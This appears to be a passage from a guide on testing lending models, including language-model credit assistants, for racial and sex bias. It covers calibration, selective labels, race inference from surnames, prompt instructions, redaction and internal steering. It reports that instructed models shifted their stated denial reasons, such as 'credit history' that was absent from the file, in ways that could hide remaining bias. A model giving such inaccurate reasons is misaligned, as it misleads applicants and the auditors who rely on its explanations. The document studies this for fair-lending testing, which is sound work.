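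The most likely cause is miscalibration. The platform would not release its risk scores, so Coots and colleagues trained their own model on the same variables, leaving out race and sex. Their model substantially underestimated the default risk of Black borrowers and slightly overestimated that of women, while its predictions for white, Hispanic, Asian and male borrowers were accurate. The platform's own prices fit this pattern. Among borrowers paying the same interest rate, Black borrowers defaulted more often than white borrowers, and women slightly less often than men.

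Their model was XGBoost, a conventional method that combines many decision trees. Because it was not a language model, the audit shows how to test a lender's pricing but not which groups a language-model credit assistant would misjudge.

Adding race and sex to the model corrected the miscalibration. It barely changed the AUC, which went from 0.665 to 0.667, but it would have changed who got loans and at what price:

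| Group | Change in approval rate | Change in average APR |
|---|---|---|
| Black | −3 points | +0.8 points |
| White, Hispanic and Asian | about +1 point | little change |
| Men | −0.5 points | +0.3 points |
| Women | +1.5 points | little change |

US law forbids lenders from using such a model. With the variables it had, the platform could treat applicants without regard to race and sex or charge equally risky people similar prices, but not both. In principle, it could look for the information the model lacks. Coots and colleagues suggest one possibility is that some borrowers have less access to family or friends who can help in a bad month. It isn't clear how a lender would measure that.

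A matched-pair test would have found nothing here, because race and sex were not inputs to the risk model. The profit test can also miss discrimination. A lender that turned away minority applicants at random but priced loans correctly for the rest would pass. A lender that used race to predict default accurately could also pass, although that is disparate treatment.

Profit tests are harder to apply to mortgages. Bhutta, Hizmo and Ringo explain in *How Much Does Racial Bias Affect Mortgage Lending?* (2024) that researchers rarely have data on the profit from each loan and use defaults instead. But the government guarantees many mortgages, so a default may cost the lender little. Borrowers of different races also tend to pay off their loans early at different rates, which changes the profit even when nobody defaults.

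### GPT-4 Turbo's interest rates and actual delinquency

Bowen and colleagues compared a language model's recommendations with borrowers' later repayment. They took 1,000 approved mortgages from 2022, with real credit scores, and asked GPT-4 Turbo to recommend an interest rate for each without stating race. They then checked which borrowers had fallen at least 30 days behind by September 2024, and about 9.7% had. Falling 30 days behind is much less serious than default, and many of these borrowers will have caught up.

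The model's rates predicted delinquency better than the real lenders' did. Borrowers whose recommended rate was one standard deviation higher were 5.9 percentage points more likely to fall behind, compared with 2.7 points for the lenders' rates. But when the regression also included the credit score, the model's figure fell to 1.3 points and was no longer statistically significant. The prompt contained the credit score, so the model's rates may have reflected little else.

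Bowen and colleagues then compared Black borrowers with everyone else:

| Outcome | Difference for Black borrowers | After adjusting for credit score and the two ratios |
|---|---|---|
| Delinquency | +1.1 points (not significant) | −2.5 points (not significant) |
| GPT-4 Turbo's rate, race not stated | +30 basis points | +5.5 basis points (not significant) |
| GPT-4 Turbo's rate, race stated | +68 basis points | +43 basis points |

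When the prompt left out the borrower's race, differences in credit risk accounted for most of the gap in recommended rates. When the prompt stated the borrower's race, a large gap remained after adjusting for credit risk. Bowen and colleagues conclude that the extra charge is inconsistent with maximizing profit, because Black borrowers were no more likely to fall behind on payments.

However, the delinquency figures are very imprecise. The results imply that fewer than 60 of the 1,000 borrowers were Black. The 95% interval for the unadjusted difference runs from about −7 to +9 percentage points, which is compatible with Black borrowers falling behind almost twice as often as others, or much less often.

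When race was stated, the model added about 46 basis points for each standard deviation drop in credit score, and a drop of that size went with 6.9 points more delinquency. At that rate, about 6.5 points more delinquency would justify the extra 43 basis points. The interval for the adjusted difference in delinquency runs from about −11 to +6, which only just excludes 6.5. The data therefore support the conclusion that the model overcharged Black borrowers, but not strongly.

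## When repayment or group membership is unknown

Tests on real loans often lack the data they need, because nobody observes whether a denied applicant would have repaid, and lenders outside the mortgage market rarely know their applicants' race. Matched-pair tests avoid both problems, because the tester assigns each applicant's group and compares only the model's answers.

### How missing repayment records mislead

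Researchers call the problem of unknown repayment "selective labels" because past lending decisions determine which outcomes anyone sees. This is especially a problem for a new language-model credit assistant, since the available repayment records come from loans that an older model or a loan officer approved.

Suppose an assistant gives 1,000 applicants from each of two groups a 10% risk of default. A loan officer who had also read their bank statements has already decided which of them got loans. The table shows group A and two possible versions of group B:

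| | Group A | Group B, case 1 | Group B, case 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would default if everyone got a loan | 100 of 1,000 (10%) | 100 of 1,000 (10%) | 140 of 1,000 (14%) |
| Approved by the officer | 1,000 | 500 | 600 |
| Defaults the tester sees | 100 (10%) | 25 (5%) | 60 (10%) |

In case 1, the scores are right for both groups, but the officer approved only the safer half of group B. Those borrowers default half as often as predicted, so the tester would wrongly conclude that the assistant overstates the group's risk. In case 2, the assistant understates group B's risk by four points, but the error doesn't show because the officer turned away the riskier applicants.

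*Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) proves that equal results among approved applicants do not guarantee equal results among all applicants. Equal opportunity, for example, compares groups' approval rates among good payers. If the data include only people the lender approved, that rate is 100% in every group and the gap is always zero.

The effect also appears in data from a real bank. *Characterizing Fairness Over the Set of Good Models Under Selective Labels* (2021) used 7,414 personal loan applications from Commonwealth Bank of Australia, which had funded 44.9% of them. The researchers fitted models to these records and used them to simulate a funding decision and a repayment outcome for every applicant. Testing on only the funded applicants understated the gap in predicted risk between disadvantaged and other regions, whichever scoring method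 they used. Because the outcomes were simulated from the information in the file, the experiment leaves out any effect of loan officers acting on information outside it.

### Reject inference and bounds

Lenders have long used reject inference, the practice of estimating whether denied applicants would have repaid. In the simplest form, the tester fits a model to the approved loans, uses it to predict an outcome for each denied applicant, and runs the fairness test on all applicants.

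Estimating denied applicants' default rates from approved applicants' repayment records requires two assumptions. Approved and denied applicants with the same recorded information must default at the same rate if given loans, and every kind of applicant must have had some chance of approval. The first assumption fails if loan officers acted on something that isn't in the file, such as what they learned in a phone call. The second fails if the lender refused everyone with a credit score below 620, because the estimates for those applicants must then be extrapolated from borrowers with higher scores.

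Valdrighi and colleagues give a formula for the error this can cause. When the tester compares the share of each group that would repay:

measured gap = true gap + (r_B × e_B − r_A × e_A)

Here each gap is group B's repayment rate minus group A's, r is the share of a group that the lender denied, and e is the model's average overestimate of repayment among those denied applicants. If the lender denied 50% of group B and 20% of group A, and the model overestimates repayment among denied applicants by 10 points in both groups, the estimated gap is too high by 0.5 × 10 − 0.2 × 10 = 3 points. The same prediction error in both groups therefore distorts the comparison when denial rates differ.

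Approved borrowers can default much less often than a lender's applicants as a whole would. *Fighting Sampling Bias* (Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues, 2024) studied small loans in Spain from the fintech Monedo, which had approved 1,967 applications at random. Borrowers fell at least three months behind on 66% of these loans, compared with 39% of the loans Monedo had approved in the normal way. Monedo historically approved 20–40% of applicants, so these figures imply that roughly 73–84% of the people it normally refused would have fallen that far behind.

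Treating every denied applicant as a defaulter reduced the AUC of a newly trained scoring model from 0.798 to 0.668, while the best reject-inference method raised it to 0.817. Kozodoi and colleagues found that accounting for denied applicants helped more in evaluation than in training. AUC estimates based only on approved loans were typically off by 0.12. They reduced this error to 0.01 by repeatedly drawing outcomes for denied applicants from an existing scoring model's default probabilities and averaging the results. They measured accuracy, not gaps between groups, so a fairness tester can't assume the same improvement.

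A tester who doesn't trust any such model can calculate bounds. In case 1, the 500 denied applicants from group B could all have repaid or all have defaulted, so the group's true default rate lies between 2.5% and 52.5%. The width of that range always equals the share of applicants the lender denied, so the bounds are uninformative for a selective lender. Even if a lender denies only 5% of applicants, the range is five percentage points wide, which is large compared with most mortgage default rates.

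Assumptions about the denied applicants narrow the range. If they were at least as likely to default as the approved applicants but no more than three times as likely, group B's default rate lies between 5% and 10%. The tester should vary that factor of three and report the value at which the conclusion changes. *The Fragility of Fairness* (2024), which develops this kind of sensitivity analysis, also notes that the test should cover at least the population on which the lender will use the model. For a credit assistant, that population is everyone who applies, including those who are denied.

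### Random approvals and other lenders' records

A lender can get the missing outcomes directly by approving some applicants it would normally refuse. It might pick one in ten at random from those just below its cut-off, and the tester would then count each of their loans ten times. This method needs no assumption about what the officers knew, as long as the choice is random and nobody overrides it. But the results apply only to the kind of applicants the lender sampled, so they reveal little about people far below the cut-off.

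The lender also has to accept some losses, which keeps these samples small. With 200 randomly approved applicants from each group and default rates around 20%, a test can reliably detect a difference in default rates only if it is about 11 percentage points or more.

Sometimes an outside event changes approvals almost at random. *How Costly is Noise?* (Blattner and Nelson, 2021) uses the timing of US bank examinations under the Community Reinvestment Act, which encourages banks to serve their local communities. Banks approve more mortgages just before an examination, and the additional borrowers show how applicants near the cut-off repay. The method assumes that the timing affects repayment only by changing who gets a loan.

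Blattner and Nelson also looked up denied mortgage applicants' other debts. More than 90% of the applicants in their sample had at least one loan or credit card on their credit report. The researchers counted someone as a defaulter if they fell 90 days behind on a credit card, car loan or home-equity loan within two years of applying for the mortgage.

This approach assumes that default on those debts predicts mortgage default equally well for approved and denied applicants, and for each group. The researchers could check the connection only among people who got mortgages. Someone who keeps up a $300 car payment might still struggle with a $2,000 mortgage payment. Some lenders also don't report to the main credit bureaus. If one group borrows from them more often, more of that group's defaults will be missing from the records.

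### Thin credit files

Using these records, Blattner and Nelson found that a common US credit score, VantageScore 3.0, predicted default less well for some groups. Its AUC was 7% lower for minority applicants than for others, and 9% lower for applicants in the bottom quarter by income than for everyone else. In a separate model of mortgage lending, they estimated that the random error in scores had a standard deviation 2.2 times as large for minority applicants as for others.

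Some of these applicants have thin files, with few accounts or only a few years of history. To see why that matters, imagine that half of all applicants have a 5% risk of default and half have a 25% risk. With a thick file, the score puts 90% of people in the right half, and with a thin file it gets only 70% right. The default rates are then:

| | Good score | Bad score |
|---|---|---|
| Thick file | 7% | 23% |
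| Thin file | 11% | 19% |

A lender that knows these rates and approves anyone below 10% will lend to thick-file applicants with good scores but to nobody with a thin file, even though half the thin-file applicants have a risk of only 5%. If one group has more thin files, it will get fewer loans. A calibration test would find nothing wrong, because all four percentages are accurate.

A better model may not do much to reduce the gap in accuracy between groups. Blattner and Nelson trained a separate model for each group and gave minority borrowers more weight in training, but neither change meaningfully reduced the gap. Differences in the contents of the credit files explained about half of it. Blattner and Nelson estimate that making scores equally precise for all groups would cut the disparities in mortgage approval rates by about half.

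A language model can't recover payment history that nobody recorded. It could use other evidence, such as rent payments in a bank statement, but a lender would have to test whether this improves predictions for people with thin credit files. The tester should therefore report the AUC for each group as well as calibration.

### Inferring race from a name and address

Blattner and Nelson didn't know their borrowers' race and had to infer it, as most testers outside the mortgage market do. Even in the mortgage records that Lewis-Faupel and Tenev studied, 11.9% of applications had no race or ethnicity. The usual substitute is Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG), which estimates the probability that a person belongs to each group. The CFPB's *Using publicly available information to proxy for unidentified race and ethnicity* (2014) describes the version the agency used to examine lenders:

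1. Look up the applicant's surname in a census list, which gives the percentage of people with that name who belong to each of six racial and ethnic groups.
2. Find the small census area that contains the applicant's address.
3. For each group, calculate the share of its adult members nationwide who live in that area.
4. Combine the two sources with Bayes' rule.

The rule multiplies the two figures for each group and divides by the total, so that the probabilities add up to 100%:

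P(group | surname, place) = P(group | surname) × P(place | group) / Σ [P(group | surname) × P(place | group)]

Take an applicant named Smith. According to the census list, 73% of people with that name are white. To keep the arithmetic short, treat the other 27% as Black, and suppose the applicant lives in a neighbourhood that is 60% white and 40% Black. The US adult population was 67% white and 12% Black in 2010. Since the neighbourhood's size cancels out, we can replace P(place | group) with the group's share of the neighbourhood divided by its share of the country:

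| | White | Black |
|---|---|---|
| People named Smith | 0.73 | 0.27 |
| Neighbourhood share / national share | 0.60 / 0.67 = 0.90 | 0.40 / 0.12 = 3.33 |
| Product | 0.65 | 0.90 |
| Probability | 42% | 58% |

The applicant is probably Black, even though most Smiths and most of the neighbours are white. The neighbourhood's share of Black residents is more than three times the national figure, which outweighs the evidence from the name. Some names are more informative than Smith. *Privacy-Preserving Race/Ethnicity Estimation for Algorithmic Bias Measurement in the U.S* (2024) reports that someone named Diaz in the California ZIP code 90403 has an 81% probability of being Hispanic and a 13% probability of being white.

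Multiplying the figures is valid only if surname and location are unrelated within each group. McCartan, Fisher and colleagues (2023), in *Estimating Racial Disparities When Race is Not Observed*, point out that an Asian American named Gupta is more likely than other Asian Americans to live in the eastern US. *A calibrated BISG for inferring race from surname and geolocation* (2023) addresses this by adding voter-file data on where surnames occur.

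The CFPB checked BISG on 190,435 mortgage applications with reported race. The correlation between an applicant's estimated probability of belonging to a group and their reported membership in it was 0.83 for Asian and Pacific Islander applicants, 0.81 for Hispanic applicants, 0.77 for white applicants and 0.70 for Black applicants. It was 0.06 for Native American applicants and 0.05 for multiracial applicants, so BISG is nearly useless for testing how a lender treats these two groups.

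The CFPB had to drop another 12% of the original sample, nearly always because the surname was not on the list. The list leaves out rare surnames, and *Observing Context Improves Disparity Estimation when Race is Unobserved* (2024) notes that many of these belong to minorities, so the omissions may not be random.

### How wrong labels change a gap

Suppose a lender approves 60% of group A and 40% of group B. The tester's labels are right for 95% of the people labelled A and 80% of those labelled B. If the mislabelled people have the same approval rates as the rest of their true group, the tester will measure:

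labelled A: 0.95 × 60% + 0.05 × 40% = 59%

labelled B: 0.80 × 40% + 0.20 × 60% = 44%

The measured gap is 15 points instead of 20. In general, this kind of error multiplies the gap by the sum of the two accuracies minus one, here 0.95 + 0.80 − 1 = 0.75. The error can also change the result of a four-fifths check. If the true approval rates were 60% and 46%, the same errors would raise the measured approval-rate ratio from 0.77, below the 0.8 threshold, to 0.82, above it.

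But BISG's errors are not random. Because it relies on the neighbourhood, it tends to mislabel Black people in mostly white areas and white people in mostly Black areas. If incomes also differ between those areas, the mislabelled people will have unusual approval rates for their group. The next table keeps the true rates at 60% and 40% but compares random errors with errors that depend on the neighbourhood:

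| | People | Approved, random errors | Approved, errors linked to place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled A, truly A | 950 | 570 | 590 |
| Labelled A, truly B | 50 | 20 | 30 |
| Labelled B, truly B | 400 | 160 | 150 |
| Labelled B, truly A | 100 | 60 | 40 |
| **Measured gap** | | **15 points** | **24 points** |

In the last column, the group B members whom the tester mislabels live in richer areas and get more approvals than the rest of their group. The mislabelled group A members live in poorer areas and get fewer approvals than the rest of theirs. The labels therefore partly reflect neighbourhood instead of group, which exaggerates the gap. If the mislabelled people differed from their groups in the opposite direction, the measured gap would be even smaller than 15 points.

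### Thresholds, weights and regression

A tester who has only probabilities of group membership can use a threshold rule, which labels someone as a group member if the probability is at least, say, 80%. In the CFPB's sample, this rule labeled 8,314 applicants as Hispanic, while 11,073 had reported being Hispanic. About 13% of those it labeled Hispanic were not, and it missed 35% of the applicants who were.

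Probability weighting avoids the cut-off by splitting each person between groups. The applicant named Smith would count as 0.58 of a Black applicant and 0.42 of a white one. Coots and colleagues used such weights in their fintech audit and checked the results by assigning each borrower to the most likely group.

Weighting often understates disparities. For example, if every applicant had a 50% probability of being Black, the weighted approval rates for Black and white applicants would be identical, whatever the lender did. McCartan and colleagues show that weighting is accurate only if race is unrelated to approval among applicants with the same name, location and other recorded details. If Black applicants are approved less often than white applicants who share these details, the weighted gap is too small.

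Regression uses the same probabilities differently. It measures how much the approval rate falls as the probability of being Black rises. Suppose two neighbourhoods have 1,000 applicants each, and every applicant has an 80% probability of being Black in the first and a 20% probability in the second. The lender approves 60% of white applicants and 40% of Black applicants in both places, so it approves 44% of applicants in the first neighbourhood and 56% in the second. The approval rate falls by 12 points as the probability rises by 0.6, and 12/0.6 gives the correct gap of 20 points between white and Black applicants.

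Regression goes wrong if the neighbourhood itself affects approval. The last column of this table assumes that everyone in the first neighbourhood, whatever their race, is six points less likely to get a loan:

| Method | Gap when place has no effect of its own | Gap when it does |
|---|---|---|
| Truth | 20.0 points | 23.6 points |
| 80% threshold | 12.0 points | 18.0 points |
| Probability weights | 7.2 points | 10.8 points |
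| Regression | 20.0 points | 30.0 points |

Fisher, Lesnik and Schäfer (2025), in *Principled Frequentist Estimation of Racial Disparity in Credit Approval under Unobserved Race*, suggest inferring race from surname alone when location affects approval. This removes the bias from location but gives noisier estimates, particularly for Black applicants, whose surnames are less distinctive. In the CFPB's data, the correlation between inferred and reported race for Black applicants was 0.40 using surnames alone, compared with 0.70 using BISG, which combines surname and location.

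Fisher and colleagues, who work for the vendor Stratyfy, also adjust the starting probabilities for income, because mortgage applicants differ from the general population. In a partly simulated test on 2023 mortgage data from Los Angeles, the typical error in the Black–white approval-rate ratio was 2.2 percentage points with their approach, compared with 10.6 using probability weights and unadjusted starting probabilities. Part of the improvement therefore comes from the income adjustment rather than the change of method.

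McCartan and colleagues still use location, but they compare people with different surnames in the same place. They tested their method, called BIRDiE, on North Carolina voters, whose race is on record. The true gap between Black and white voters in Democratic registration was 54.6 percentage points. The most popular existing method estimated a gap of 24.1 points, and BIRDiE estimated 48.5.

Both alternatives assume that a surname has no effect of its own on the outcome. That is plausible for voter registration but questionable for a language-model credit assistant that reads the applicant's name. The assumption fails if the assistant penalizes some Black applicants because of their surnames, which is the kind of bias the tester is trying to detect. The tester can check for a surname effect with a matched-pair test that changes only the surname, and a lender can leave names out of the prompt.

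### Bounds on the true gap

The probabilities alone are consistent with a wide range of gaps. In the last column of the table of methods, where place has an effect of its own, the lender approved 380 people in the first neighbourhood, where 200 of the 1,000 applicants were white, so between 180 and 380 of the approvals went to Black applicants. In the second neighbourhood, the lender approved 560 people, who could include anywhere from none to all of the 200 Black applicants. Across both neighbourhoods, the Black approval rate is therefore between 18% and 58%, and the gap could be anything from 58 percentage points in favour of white applicants to 22 in favour of Black applicants.

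Two assumptions narrow the range of possible gaps considerably. The first is that Black applicants in each neighbourhood are approved no more often than white ones, which makes the weighted gap a lower limit. The second is that people of the same race are approved no more often in the mostly Black neighbourhood than in the other, which makes the regression gap an upper limit. Under both assumptions, the true gap lies between 10.8 and 30 points. Either assumption could fail for some lenders, but both are easier to defend than the claim that any single method is exactly right.

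## Correcting a disparity and testing again

A lender whose assistant fails a fairness test can change the prompt, remove information from the file, adjust the model's internal state or switch to another model. Most of these changes are quick, so a lender can try dozens in a week. With that many attempts, one may well pass the original test by luck.

### Telling the model to be fair

The easiest fix is to add a sentence to the prompt. Bowen and colleagues reran their main GPT-4 Turbo experiment on the same 1,000 mortgage applications, adding "You should use no bias in making this decision" before each question. In another version, they told the model to comply with fair-lending law.

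| Added instruction | Black–white approval gap | Interest-rate gap |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8.5 points | 35 basis points |
| Comply with fair-lending law | about 2.5 points | about 25 basis points |
| Use no bias | none detected | 14 basis points |

The approval result for "use no bias" is strong. If the standard error was about 0.5 points, as in the original test, the data rule out a remaining gap of more than about one point. The remaining gap of 14 basis points in interest rates matters more, because it costs about $10,500 over 30 years on the average loan of $334,000.

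The instruction lowered the recommended rates for both groups, by about 11 basis points for white applicants and about 32 for Black applicants. A lender would need to check that the lower rates still cover its losses.

Agarwal and colleagues had much less success with four small open models and a neighbourhood signal. They tried telling each model to ignore the neighbourhood's demographics, and casting it as a fair-lending examiner who knows that using them is illegal. The table shows the average gap in denial rates between minority and white tracts, in percentage points:

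| Model | No instruction | Ignore demographics | Act as examiner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 12.0 | 5.6 | 14.1 |
| Llama-Open-Finance-8B | 8.8 | 8.2 | 9.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 4.1 | 4.6 | 3.8 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.6 | near zero | 1.8 |

Instructing Qwen more generally to be fair and comply with the Equal Credit Opportunity Act raised its gap from 4.1 to 6.8 points. No instruction helped all four models.

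The disparity in stated reasons became more common under both prompts. Without an instruction, the models cited "Other" significantly more often for minority tracts in 20 of the 60 combinations of model, state and group. The number rose to 35 with the general instruction and 29 with the examiner role. For Black tracts in Illinois, Qwen cited "Other" in 68.1% of denials with the general instruction, against 41.7% for the matched white tracts. Without the instruction, the figures were 61.1% and 46.2%. Qwen also gave fewer codes in total for the minority-tract versions, so an auditor who only counted codes would have missed the problem. These comparisons cover applications that the model denied in both versions. Each prompt changes which applications those are, so part of the increase could come from the change in sample.

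Telling Llama-3.1-8B to ignore demographics more than halved its gap in denials. But with that instruction, the model cited credit history more often for minority tracts in 10 of the 15 combinations. It had shown no such disparity before, and the file contained no credit history. Someone who retested only the decisions would have concluded that the instruction worked.

### Why the two studies disagree

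GPT-4 Turbo is much larger than the other four models and probably follows instructions better. Its prompt also stated the applicant's race, so "no bias" had an obvious meaning. Agarwal and colleagues' models had to recognize a neighbourhood percentage as a proxy, and they had no credit score to rely on instead.

The position of the instruction may matter too. Bowen and colleagues put theirs right before each question, while Agarwal and colleagues put theirs in the system message, the general instructions that come before the application. Agarwal and colleagues acknowledge that their generic chat format may have changed how strongly the models responded to the instruction.

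The difference in signals seems to be an important part of the explanation, because the largest reduction came from an instruction that named the neighbourhood. It can't be the only cause, since the same instruction slightly widened Qwen's gap. Separating the causes would require testing the same instructions on large and small models with both signals. Bowen and colleagues tested their instructions only with stated race, so we don't know whether "use no bias" would remove the smaller gaps they found with names.

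### Judging whether the fix worked

A common mistake is to declare success because a gap is no longer statistically significant. Suppose that in 1,000 matched pairs, an assistant denies 60 files only when the applicant is presented as Black and 30 only when the applicant is presented as white. After the lender changes the prompt, those counts fall to 40 and 25. The gap has fallen from 3 percentage points to 1.5, and McNemar's test no longer rejects equal denial rates (χ² = 3.5).

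The lender hasn't shown that the new prompt is fair, because the 95% interval for the remaining gap runs from about −0.1 to 3.1 points. It hasn't even shown that the prompt helped. If the two tests used different files, the interval for the improvement runs from −0.9 to 3.9 points. The tester should estimate the improvement directly:

improvement = gap with the old prompt − gap with the new prompt

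Running both prompts on the same files usually makes this estimate more precise, because the tester can calculate the change for each file and average the changes.

Even an instruction that narrows the gap between groups can have odd effects on individual answers. Christian and Mazor (2026), in *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models*, gave two models 65 yes-or-no decisions about people, including loan approvals. They wrote eight versions of each, covering four racial groups and two genders, and a "blind" version with neither. They then measured how far the logit margin between "yes" and "no" moved from the model's blind answer:

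| Prompt | GPT-4.1 | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Race and gender stated, no instruction | 3.85 | 1.34 |
| Told not to discriminate | 4.85 | 2.48 |
| Told to ignore race and gender | 4.64 | 2.49 |
| Told to answer as if it didn't know them | 9.24 | 5.46 |

The instructions reduced some of the average differences between groups, but they all moved the answers further from those the model would have given without knowing race and gender. In some cases they also made the models more likely to answer yes overall. A blind answer isn't necessarily a good credit decision, but the lender can get one by leaving race and gender out.

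### Removing the signal from the file

Redaction works only if the model never receives the original. Christian and Mazor put the full and redacted versions in one conversation and told the model to consider only the redacted one. They could no longer detect an average difference between groups, but the answers were still far from those the models gave when they saw only the redacted version, by 7.25 for GPT-4.1 and 3.81 for Qwen.

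The models could also send a rewritten request to a fresh copy of themselves. When told to ignore race and gender, GPT-4.1 used this option only 24% of the time. Its rewritten requests never explicitly mentioned race or gender, but a third of them revealed gender through pronouns, as did 78% of Qwen's. A lender should therefore redact the file with separate software, and check the results, before the file reaches the assistant.

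A name or a line stating the applicant's race is easy to delete, but the remaining text may still contain proxies for the applicant's demographic group, such as a university, an employer, a neighbourhood or a distinctive style of writing. Lenders already review the inputs of conventional models for proxies. In *The Fair Lending Model*, Black, Bogen and colleagues (2026) interviewed 35 people who work in or around US fair lending. One interviewee described lists of red variables that models may not use, yellow ones that need further analysis and green ones with a clear connection to credit. A language model that reads letters has no fixed list of variables to review.

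Removing a variable may also discard useful information. Upstart, a US lending platform whose conventional machine-learning model considers applicants' education, adjusted the variable instead. Relman Colfax's *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network’s Lending Model* (2024) explains that Upstart stopped grouping universities by average admission-test scores and began using graduates' incomes. It then adjusted the income figures so that universities where at least 80% of students belong to one racial minority had the same average as the rest. A university whose graduates earn 10% more than the average for these minority-serving institutions now counts the same as one whose graduates earn 10% more than the average for the other universities. This removes the average difference between the two groups of universities but keeps the differences within each.

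After redaction, the original matched-pair test may be useless. If the software deletes every name, swapping names produces two identical prompts, and any difference in the answers is noise. The tester should still run unredacted files through the software to check that it catches all the names. The tester should also vary signals that the software wasn't built to remove. For example, two versions of a letter could give the same facts in different dialects, or mention different community organizations.

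The tester can also check the redacted files by training a separate model to guess applicants' groups from them. Income and debt alone will usually allow some correct guesses, so the tester should compare these guesses with ones based only on the financial figures. If the text makes the guesses much more accurate, it still contains signals of group membership. A matched-pair test can then show whether the assistant responds to those signals.

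### Adjusting the model's internal state

A lender that runs an open model on its own computers can also intervene inside it. Cook and Kazinnik did this with control vectors, lists of numbers that shift the model's internal state in a chosen direction. In outline, they:

1. Wrote pairs of sentences that differed only in "Black" or "white", such as one about a man with good credit applying for a loan.
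2. Recorded the model's internal state at each layer for both sentences and took the difference.
3. Used a standard statistical method, principal component analysis, to find the main direction, v, that these differences had in common.
4. Added a multiple of v to the internal state while the model processed an application:

adjusted state = original state + α × v

The number α controls the strength and direction of the adjustment. Cook and Kazinnik tried values from −0.2 to 0.2 in steps of 0.02 and kept whichever gave the smallest average difference between the interest rates for Black and white versions of the same applicants. The differences fell by 33% on average across models and tests, and by up to about 70%. These are the results with race stated and the longer prompt:

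| Model | Average absolute rate difference before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 32.4 basis points | 9.5 |
| Command R | 23.5 | 12.8 |
| Command R+ | 17.6 | 12.0 |
| Mistral v0.3 | 14.0 | 3.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 6.5 | 6.1 |

The method never eliminated the differences. When a university signalled race in the short prompt, Mistral's average difference fell from 29.3 to 16.1 basis points, but the number of applicants who got different rates rose from 58 to 72 out of 197.

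These reductions are probably overstated, because Cook and Kazinnik chose α using the same 197 simulated applicants on which they report the results. They also tried zero, which leaves the model unchanged, so the best setting could not look worse than no adjustment. Tuning alone is unlikely to explain the fall from 32.4 to 9.5, but it could explain the fall from 6.5 to 6.1.

A more serious obstacle for a lender is that Cook and Kazinnik adjusted only one group's applications. For four of the five models in the table, that was the white group, so the adjustment would mostly raise white applicants' rates to match those of Black applicants. To use the method this way, the lender would need to know each applicant's race and process the application differently because of it, which is hard to reconcile with the ban on disparate treatment. The lender could apply the same adjustment to everyone,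 but Cook and Kazinnik didn't report the effect of doing so.

### Equal decisions with unequal internals

Cook and Kazinnik worry that a prompt instruction may mask bias without removing it. Similarly, Tripathy and Buckmann found that Gemma-3 approved applicants with Black and white names almost equally often, even though its internal state differed between the two groups.

To see whether this difference could affect the model's decisions, they took 32 approved applications with white names and pushed the model's internal state towards the average for Black names. When they added 40 times the usual difference in the middle layers, nearly all the approvals became denials. Pushing denied applications with Black names towards the white average produced few approvals. The effect was also uneven in Qwen2.5, but the intervention was most effective on applications with Black names. In Llama 3.1,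 it mostly made the output incoherent.

As a control, Tripathy and Buckmann repeated the experiment with differences between two sets of white names or two sets of Black names. These had much less effect on decisions, which suggests that not just any change of name would have produced the original result. But the differences within a race were also much smaller to begin with, so part of the contrast may come from their size rather than their direction.

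At its usual size, the difference is only about 1% as large as the internal state itself and had no measurable effect on approvals. Multiplying it by 40 creates a disturbance that no normal application would cause, so the result does not mean that Gemma-3 discriminates in ordinary use. Equal treatment still depends on the model's later processing, though, and Tripathy and Buckmann found that people can make such a model's decisions biased by changing its instructions or training. A lender should therefore repeat the fairness test after any change to the prompt or the model, even one unrelated to race.

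Tripathy and Buckmann recommend that auditors test a model's internal states as well as its outputs. This seems a reasonable extra check on open models, but nobody has shown that a large internal difference predicts which assistants will later treat applicants unequally. Lenders that rent a model over the internet usually can't see its internal states.

### Searching for a less discriminatory model

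Lenders that use conventional models often respond to a disparity by looking for a less discriminatory alternative, a model that performs about as well with a smaller disparity. Under the disparate impact doctrine, a lender may have to adopt such an alternative if it meets the same business need.

*The Legal Duty to Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2024) argues that a less discriminatory algorithm nearly always exists, because many different models can predict an outcome about equally well. *Statistical Guarantees in the Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2025) supports this with experiments on public data. Disparity varied widely between models, but accuracy usually differed by less than 5% between the best and worst. The main exception was random forests trained on HMDA data, where choosing the model with the smallest disparity could lower accuracy by about 5%. The study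 warns that lenders' much larger data sets may give different results.

*Selecting for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2025) recommends comparing different types of model as well as variants of one type. For a language-model credit assistant, the candidates include different prompts, thresholds and underlying models. The choice of underlying model can matter a lot. When Bowen and colleagues tested eight models on the same applications, the approval gaps ranged from zero to 32 points.

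The lender then has to decide how much accuracy it will give up. Suppose it has these options:

| Version | AUC | Approval-rate ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Current assistant | 0.720 | 0.78 |
| Shorter prompt | 0.716 | 0.86 |
| Different model | 0.700 | 0.93 |

A lender that accepts no fall in AUC keeps the current assistant. One that accepts a 1% fall can switch to the shorter prompt, and one that accepts a 3% fall can switch to the different model.

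Black and colleagues found that lenders make this choice inconsistently. A few interviewees described generating thousands of candidate models and picking the fairest of those that performed within 1–2% of the best. Most reported removing one variable at a time and retraining. Many lenders would accept almost no loss of accuracy, and one interviewee recalled modellers arguing that a change of 0.000001 in the AUC mattered. Another pointed out that lenders let a model's performance fall by 2.5% or 5% before they retrain it, so they have little basis for rejecting a similar loss that would reduce a disparity.

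Many lenders also keep data on race and sex away from the people who build the models. One engineer described modellers who were told to change a model but not allowed to see the analysis that showed why. The interviewees said that regulators' examinations motivated this work more than lawsuits did. The CFPB has since removed disparate impact liability from Regulation B, which may weaken that motivation.

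### The Upstart monitorship

The best public account of such a search at a working lender comes from Upstart. In December 2020 it agreed with two advocacy groups, the NAACP Legal Defense Fund and the Student Borrower Protection Center, to let the law firm Relman Colfax monitor its lending model.

The monitor found no evidence that any single variable acted as a close proxy for race or sex, but it cautioned that variables could combine inside the model in ways its method would miss. It found lower approval rates for Black applicants, with an approval-rate ratio below 0.90, its threshold for investigating further. It searched for alternatives and found one that would probably have been viable and reduced the disparity. Upstart updated its model before the monitor finished its analysis, so the monitor never recommended adopting the alternative.

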